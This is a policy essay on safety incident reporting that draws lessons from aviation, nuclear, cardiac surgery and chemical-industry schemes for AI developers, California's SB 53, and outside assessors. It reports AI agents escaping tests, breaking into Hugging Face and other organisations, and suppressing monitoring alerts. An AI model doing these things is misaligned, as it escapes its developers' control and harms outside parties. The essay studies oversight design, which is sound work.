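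The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. These counts are a poor guide to how dangerous flying is. For example, reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

A single report can still reveal a pattern. A pilot flying to Las Vegas on a moonless night descended to 3,500 feet and followed the controllers' directions. He had to ask at least three times before they told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

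NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that staff do not verify the reports. NASA also can't order anyone to fix a hazard. ASRS depends on public money, and AIN's *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (2006) credits aviation trade groups with helping to prevent a funding cut in 2005 that could have closed it. By then many pilots and airlines had an interest in keeping it open.

### When airlines and pilots fell out

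Airlines also run their own programmes for pilots to report mistakes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. The pilots' union, the airline and the FAA must all agree to each one, and any of them can end it by refusing to take part (Levin, *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program*, 2008). Delta's programme stopped in 2006. Those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, when they came up for their two-yearly renewal.

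Unions accused the airlines of breaking their word and punishing pilots who had filed reports. At American, the union's safety chief blamed a lack of trust, while the airline's flight safety manager said the company wanted to renew. Other motives may have played a part, since Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) noted that the programme ended during contract negotiations. A renewal date gives either side something to bargain with, even when both think the programme prevents crashes.

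Delta and its pilots agreed on a revised programme in January 2009. It resembled the one at Northwest Airlines, which had merged with Delta three months earlier (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). Agreement was probably easier because pilots in the same company already accepted a working example. American restored its programme that March. In *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), the foundation's president said the industry still needed to protect the data from release in court, which an agreement between an airline and its pilots can't guarantee.

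### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body they fund. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of nuclear regulation, thinks they acted out of financial fear. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the plants effectively insured one another, so each company stood to lose money from the others' accidents.

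INPO sends a team of experienced plant operators to inspect each site. The team's findings can be severe, but INPO keeps both the findings and its plant ratings confidential. Chief executives from every American nuclear plant take part in INPO and can put pressure on a colleague whose plant is doing badly. Claims Journal (2010) quotes Michael Morris, who chaired a power company with a nuclear plant, as saying that the chief executives' involvement was "the key to the success of INPO".

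Chief executives also have reasons besides embarrassment to listen to INPO. Devanney believes it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can close a plant. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO can therefore normally keep its findings private and still threaten a company that ignores them.

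American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. But running time measures reliability more directly than safety, and every American plant joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gave most of the credit for improvement to the companies' staff.

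The inspections did not prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Lochbaum (2017) describes how its managers repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. Eventually, only a thin layer of metal held back the cooling water. Lochbaum thinks a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island.

### New York's heart surgery reports

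New York State has collected data on heart bypass operations since 1989. Hospitals must send the state each patient's risk factors and whether the patient survived, and auditors compare samples of the data with medical records. Independent surgeons and cardiologists advise on the analysis, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. The state publishes results for hospitals and individual surgeons, though the surgeons' results became public only after the newspaper *Newsday* sued for them.

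The published rate allows for how ill the patients were:

adjusted death rate = (actual rate / expected rate) × state average

Suppose the state average is 2% and a surgeon loses 6 of 200 patients, or 3%. If the records suggest that 2% of such patients would normally die, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 3%. If the hospital records more risk factors and the expected rate rises to 3%, the adjusted rate falls to 2% and the surgeon looks average, although the patients and their care haven't changed.

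Hospitals recorded many more risk factors after publication began. Some of the increase may have come from better record-keeping, but critics suspected that hospitals were exaggerating. Some surgeons admitted in surveys that they had turned away very ill patients for fear of hurting their results. Auditors can catch an invented risk factor by reading the patient's chart, but refusals are harder to catch because patients who are turned away never enter the data.

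The reports contained useful information. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Yet good results didn't bring hospitals or surgeons a larger share of patients. Stony Brook University's *Study shows cardiac surgeon report cards do not influence referrals* (2013) described a survey of 317 cardiologists in the state. Nearly all knew of the surgeons' results, but they did not use them when referring patients.

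Surgeons took more notice, and those with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Jha and Epstein, quoted in MDedge, said the data seemed to have "a critical impact on practicing surgeons' livelihood". These departures may have saved lives, but chance would also have made a few good surgeons look bad. If each patient has a 2% risk of dying, a surgeon has about a 5% chance of losing five or more out of 100.

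### The chemical industry's code

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public tended to blame the whole industry. Nash observes that trade associations impose such programs mainly in industries that people don't trust. Every member had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies had to have, but companies chose their own targets for cutting pollution.

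Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside had to check the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

King and Lenox tested whether the code worked, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were from that figure. Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, but also dirtier than others in their line of business.

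Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, which meant estimating the code's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their evidence that the code failed to speed up members' improvement is therefore stronger than their evidence that it slowed it down. The companies also reported their own emissions, so if members reported more fully at the start, they would have looked dirtier compared with non-members than they really were.

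Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that published only its members' progress could have claimed a success. The comparison with non-members makes that claim doubtful. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership as cover, because critics found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones once they had all signed the same code.

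In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reports that the association later replaced the initiative's leadership, brought in outside verification and created a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He thinks these changes seem to have helped, and found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. This is encouraging from someone who had criticised the scheme, though it doesn't show which changes mattered.

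### Five conditions

| Condition | Evidence for it | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the reporter | Near-miss reports collapsed when the FAA revoked immunity; airline programmes lapsed in disputes over discipline | New York compels hospitals to report and names surgeons |
| A recipient the reporter trusts | Pilots reported to NASA after avoiding the FAA; INPO sends experienced operators | New York's hospitals must report whether they trust the state or not |
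| A penalty for silence | New York's legal duty; insurance and the NRC behind INPO; pilots who don't file lose the waiver | Responsible Care had almost none, and did poorly |
| Checks on the data | New York's audits; INPO's site visits; Responsible Care's apparent improvement after outside verification | NASA does not verify reports |
| Use by someone who can act | The FAA fixed hazards; nuclear chief executives pressed their peers; low-rated surgeons left practice | Patients and cardiologists mostly ignored New York's reports, which continued |

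The evidence that a trusted recipient matters is stronger than most, because pilots had ignored a similar promise of immunity when it came from the FAA. But other things also changed when NASA took over. The aviation organisations began urging their members to report, and AOPA describes an FAA official who fought to make the immunity strong. NASA's independence may have increased reporting partly by winning over the unions.

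Few schemes meet all five conditions, and the ones that don't suggest when a designer can leave a condition out. NASA can manage without verifying reports because it doesn't rank pilots or airlines, so they have little to gain by inventing one. New York ranks surgeons, which gives them and their hospitals a reason to skew the data, so it needs auditors. It can publish names and still get data because hospitals are required to report.

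### Confidentiality and publicity

Confidentiality brings in reports that people would otherwise keep to themselves, but it also stops outsiders from judging whom to trust. NASA's system partly resolves this conflict by publishing what happened without identifying the people involved. Anyone can read how a crew misheard an instruction, but they can't use the database to find out which airline makes the most such mistakes, because NASA also removes the airlines' names.

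A person living near a nuclear plant can't read INPO's inspection findings and has to rely on the NRC to act if the findings are bad enough. New York gives the public far more information, but this leads to exaggerated risk factors and to surgeons turning patients away.

Publishing the number of reports from each company would be a poor compromise. If Larkfield, the invented AI developer, admits to four incidents in a quarter and a careless rival admits to none, readers may conclude that the rival is safer. Both companies then have a reason to report less. A measurer could instead publish whether each developer takes part, whether an inspector has checked its log, and how many serious hazards it has failed to fix by a deadline. This would tell outsiders something about each developer without penalizing the one that looked hardest for problems.

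### What would carry over to AI developers

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI. Airline and air taxi pilots alone sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, so a report about a misread altitude would be hard to trace to one pilot. If only six people at Larkfield knew that an agent had used a stolen password, their managers could guess who reported it even after an analyst had removed every name. Readers might also identify the company after its name was removed, because they may know of only one developer with that kind of agent.

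The FAA's waiver protects pilots only from the FAA, and the airline programmes broke down over discipline by employers. AI staff would face the same danger. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said after their dismissal that colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns. A confidential channel for AI staff would therefore need a commitment from both the employer and the government, and a way to settle disputes that doesn't let one side close the channel.

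A trusted recipient is easier to imagine. Like NASA, it would need technical staff and could have no power to punish. It also could not be a rival. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would understand the subject, but Responsible Care shows the risk of a trade association receiving its members' assessments when nobody checks them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three familiar problems with such arrangements. In AI, a careless developer might join to improve its image, join and then make little effort, or stay out and benefit from the members' good reputation.

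Competition would be another obstacle to peer inspection on INPO's model. Regulation had reduced economic competition among nuclear companies, so a power company lost little by letting another company's operator tour its control room. An AI developer would worry that a rival's engineer might learn how it trains its models. Inspectors from outside the industry would reduce this risk, though they might know less about where to look.

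Nuclear companies also had more reason than AI developers to care about one another's mistakes. A serious AI accident could bring stricter rules for every developer, which would give them a shared interest in preventing it. But rivals might also profit from the accident, because customers who lost confidence in one developer could move to another.

Penalties for not reporting would probably have to come from outside the industry. King and Lenox point out that competition law often limits how far companies can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement. INPO could rely on insurers and the NRC. A developer that refused an inspection by its peers today could keep training and selling models unless a government, an insurer or a major customer required it to accept one.

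Reports from AI developers would be easier to check because there are only a few leading developers. New York has to audit samples, but an inspector could visit every leading developer each year and compare its incident reports with the logs that engineers keep for their own use. The logs would need to be hard to alter, and the inspector would also have to look for incidents that staff never recorded, which are like the patients who never reached New York's data.

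Someone with the power to act on the reports would also have to read them. New York's experience suggests that publishing results for customers may not be enough, even when a bad choice can be fatal. An executive who can delay a release, or an official who can demand a fix, may do more with one good incident report than thousands of customers would with a ranking.

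## Choosing legal duties that keep reports coming

A developer can legally ignore the Future of Life Institute's next survey, but since 1 January 2026 California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish certain documents and report certain incidents. A legal duty removes the right to stop reporting, which the Cleveland Clinic used when it left its city's report card. The developer still writes the report, however, and in most cases decides whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident.

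### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the duties in some detail.

| Question | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Who must report? | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties |
| What do they publish? | A safety framework (large developers only), and a transparency report with each new model |
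| What do they send to the state? | Reports of critical safety incidents. Large developers also send summaries of their risk assessments for models used in-house |
| How fast? | Incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In-house summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| What stays confidential? | Incident reports, in-house summaries and reports from staff. From 2027 the state will publish anonymous totals each year |
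| What about false statements? | The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, in a lawsuit that only the attorney general can bring |
| Does anyone audit the reports? | No |

Keeping reports confidential should encourage developers to file them. In the earlier example with a $1 million fine for hiding an incident, reporting was cheaper than hiding if the chance of detection was above 83%, and confidentiality lowered that threshold to 2%. California's SB 53 has the same maximum fine and keeps reports confidential. Unlike the American aviation system, though, it gives a developer that reports no immunity, and the state may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. Suppose that reporting leads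 to legal trouble that costs $2 million, and that getting caught adds the same amount to the other costs. Reporting is then cheaper only if the chance of detection is above about 26%.

The fine is also small for these companies. A developer just over the revenue threshold would pay 0.2% of its annual revenue for one violation.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty from large developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers because OpenAI had promised to assign them. A company that had promised only to "consider" tiers would have avoided that complaint. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but lets developers set their own danger thresholds. Developers can still weaken a promise, but they must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification,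 within 30 days.

The rule on redactions is stronger. A developer that removes something to protect a trade secret or public safety must keep the original for five years and describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. An investigator with a subpoena could later check whether the developer was honest about the reason.

SB 53 also protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report evidence of a violation, or of a specific danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses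 it. The law doesn't list independent evaluators as protected recipients, so an employee who takes a concern to METR can't rely on this part of the law.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its author, Scott Wiener, left the audits out when he wrote SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that he predicted they could return under the next governor. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for such audits, one on independent verification organisations and one on a register of AI auditors. The state has until January 2029 to set up the register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared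 California would create its own separate standards.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. A company that operates in all three states will probably prepare one report to meet the shortest deadline, so that deadline may matter even to regulators elsewhere.

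Under EU rules in force since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can also demand information from providers and fine them for incorrect or misleading answers. A voluntary code of practice explains one way to comply, but providers that don't sign it must still meet the legal duties.

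The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. It sets no minimum of 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage, so it covers smaller harms than most of California's definition does. It is less clear how the EU rules apply to an experimental model that no European customer can use yet, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models when they attacked Hugging Face.

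### Whether the incidents of 2026 would have counted

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk causes harm;
3. developers lose control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

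A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes. This omits the fourth kind, which is the most relevant to what happened in 2026.

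The table compares the law with two proposals. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would cover, among other things, models that try to evade human oversight.

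| Incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Covered | Probably reportable |
| An OpenAI agent gets non-public data from an Australian government health site | Probably not | Covered if it was in training or testing | Depends on whether it evaded oversight |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations from test environments | Probably not | Covered | Depends on the same point |
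| OpenAI finds that agents used in-house can suppress monitoring alerts | Possibly, as the fourth kind | Not covered unless they threaten an outsider's data | Probably reportable |

The Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on how the developer reads the law. Accounts of it mention no injuries, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by a leading developer had caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which leaves only the fourth kind of incident. The agents escaped during a security test, so OpenAI could argue that it had designed the test to bring out such behaviour. A critic could reply that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and never meant the agents to escape its control. Even if the critic were right, the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially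 increased.

If the attack had counted, the deadline wouldn't have been a problem. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If OpenAI had discovered it that day, its report would have been due by 5 August in California, by 28 July under the seven-day limit in Moran's bill and by 24 July under New York's limit. Deadlines matter more for incidents that outsiders don't know about. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

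California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. Larkfield, the invented developer whose agent used a stolen staff password, took 11 days to notice and could then have waited another 15. It could also have concluded that the intrusion didn't show a higher catastrophic risk, and never reported it. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would help with late discovery. To keep developers from leaving out incidents based on their own judgment of risk, the law needs to define reportable incidents by facts that engineers can read from a log, such as whether an agent entered a system it wasn't authorized to enter.

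### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it tested its models and knew the models were dangerous. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

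Those penalties are far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, which suggests that Bonta isn't seeking fines under that law. One reason may be that what happened didn't meet the law's definition of an incident, so there was no duty to report it. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as misleading ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of the case. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

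A central issue in the dispute is OpenAI's alleged lack of openness with investigators. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena around the start of October. His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages.

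OpenAI denies stonewalling. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has identified. OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

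OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that counted only the incidents that reached outsiders would have reported a lower number. OpenAI's admission now features prominently in a lawsuit against it, and other developers have probably noticed.

The suit may still produce better information than any report so far. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private. Fifteen other states have asked OpenAI to preserve its records on Hugging Face, so the evidence should at least survive for other investigators.

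The Midas Project can publish its allegations about SB 53, but private groups like it have to sue under other laws. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in September over the same attack, also in a California court.

### Challenges in the courts and Congress

Companies can also challenge the duty to report in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to give opinions on controversial matters. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

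Elon Musk's company xAI is making a related argument against AB 2013, California's training data law. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech and destroys trade secrets. The trial court refused to suspend the law during the case, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to *xAI v Bonta a constitutional clash for training data transparency*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP thinks the case could weaken transparency laws across the country.

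SB 53 looks easier to defend than either of these laws. It lets developers redact trade secrets, and an incident report needs little more than a date, a short plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. The parts that ask a company to assess catastrophic risk may be weaker, because a developer could argue that such an assessment is an opinion on a disputed subject. Legislatures that want their laws to survive legal challenges therefore have another reason to ask for facts about events.

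Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 that effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Large developers would instead publish safety plans, and licensed auditors would check every six months whether the developers were following them.

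The draft's penalty was also harsher than California's, at up to $1 million per violation per day. If the developer in the earlier example, with $5 million of reputation to lose, hid an incident for 30 days and was fined the maximum for each day, getting caught would cost it $35 million. Reporting the incident publicly would then cost less on average than hiding it once the chance of detection exceeded about 14%.

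Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. The one on safety, the FRONTIER Act, includes incident reporting and outside verification. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), senators were discussing a separate measure that would also block some state laws, but Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules.

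Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders as eager to investigate AI companies but undecided on how Congress will handle AI. Any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. The state laws remain in force for now, and a developer that expects Congress to replace them has little reason to do more than they require.

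### The case for voluntary reports

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it can change quickly. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and by the following summer its definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the events that worried people most. Changing that definition requires a new law. From 2027 a state department will review SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September 2026, eight weeks after it announced the attack, and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will disclose far more than SB 53 requires. But OpenAI made that promise after an embarrassing public incident and can drop it.

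Opponents of SB 53 also objected to the paperwork. OpenAI warned in 2025 that the bill could go the way of California's environmental review law, a modest requirement that led to years of litigation over housing. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, quotes an analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Anthropic supported the bill because it would formalise what leading developers already did, and because companies might otherwise put growth ahead of openness. The paperwork objection is weak for incident reports, which can be a page long, but stronger for frameworks and risk assessments, which can take months of staff time without making a model safer.

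The argument that legal duties make reports less candid is harder to dismiss. Once a statement can lead to a fine, lawyers will want to edit it, and they will tend to remove the admissions that outsiders find most useful. A lawyer drafting a compulsory report might have left out OpenAI's survey answer about using models in-house before outside testing was complete, unless the law required it.

However, voluntary statements now carry legal risk too. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even those the law didn't require the developer to make. Publishing safety findings can also give the state more to quote in a lawsuit. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents could suppress monitoring, and a research paper in which the company found more capable models harder to supervise.

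A law against misleading statements could make some developers say less if they remain free to say nothing, as the threat of exposure can in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash. A duty to report removes that option for the events it covers. This is a strong reason to pair the two, and a reason to worry about SB 53, which bans misleading statements broadly but requires reports of very few incidents.

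The law could sensibly require developers to report the facts they are most tempted to hide, such as the date of an incident, what the agent did and when staff noticed, and leave explanations and opinions voluntary. Legislators could also bar the state from using a prompt and complete report as evidence in a penalty case, as the aviation system does for most violations by pilots. Bonta might object that this would protect reckless companies, but the protection could exclude incidents a developer knowingly caused, and the state could still bring a case using evidence it found elsewhere.

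### Proposals for the next laws

Moran's bill is the most direct federal plan for incident reporting. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains that the Commerce Department would choose which models the law covers. Developers of those models would have to report security breaches, attempts to evade oversight and certain dangerous capabilities within seven days, and could add details later. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. This would give the information to people with the power to act on it, which helped other reporting schemes survive.

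California may widen its law. In mid-November, advisers to Newsom recommended broader incident reporting, safety standards set by the state and a power to order emergency shutdowns. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would test models throughout their development and give regulators unredacted findings. The legislature would have to approve these recommendations.

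Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts reports that developers would publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and that the law would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline of five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them:

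- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it in-house;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei also argued that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. That is hard to reconcile with a bill that would override state laws, but the bill was an early private draft, so Anthropic may have changed its position. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause even when they follow the rules. Representative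 Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, replied that slowing down is not enough.

Anthropic's draft would also require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Regulators would then hear about some risks from someone other than the developer, which SB 53's duties on developers don't achieve. But evaluators can report only what they have seen, and a developer has a reason to show them less if it knows they must report to the government. A law that requires evaluators to report would therefore also need to give them a right of access.

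## Setting terms for outside assessors

An assessor with a right of access can still go easy on a company, especially if the company decides who gets the next contract. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe the results of testing a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must send the regulator a yearly report by a private environmental auditor.

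### Auditors that factories could not choose

Under the usual rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as if chosen to let the plant pass. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

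The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. The researchers and the regulator changed three things for the others:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that plants couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so that plants couldn't bargain over it or hold it back.
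3. They sent a second team to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's readings.

In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks also earned more.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, because honest reports allowed the regulator to punish plants that exceeded the limit. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

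Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they were randomly assigned. The old reports were therefore false mainly because of the arrangement, and replacing the auditors would have achieved little. But Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the effect of random assignment without the repeat checks is unknown.

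### The pledges of September 2026

AI developers have begun to invite assessors in, on terms that the developers largely set. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems or staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to hosting embedded assessors as a first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment and promised assessors "employee-like access".

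Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, set out the case for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. They could not see what the model had done inside the company in the preceding months, or whether the company's monitoring covered every place where staff used it. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

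GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that developers start assessments immediately, beginning with three subjects: how they monitor the agents they use in-house, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models follow their developers' intentions. It also recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might achieve little if assessors got too little access or too few resources, or if developers ignored their findings when making decisions.

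On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. This falls short of what the chief executives had promised, because a company can hire an outside auditor without giving anyone the access an employee has.

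That difference came up again in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its new assessments as supporting its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he suspects the company is retreating to the weaker promise.

### How OpenAI's terms have changed

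OpenAI's terms for outside testers used to be much stricter about publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and everything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. The contract's terms were also confidential, so testers could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

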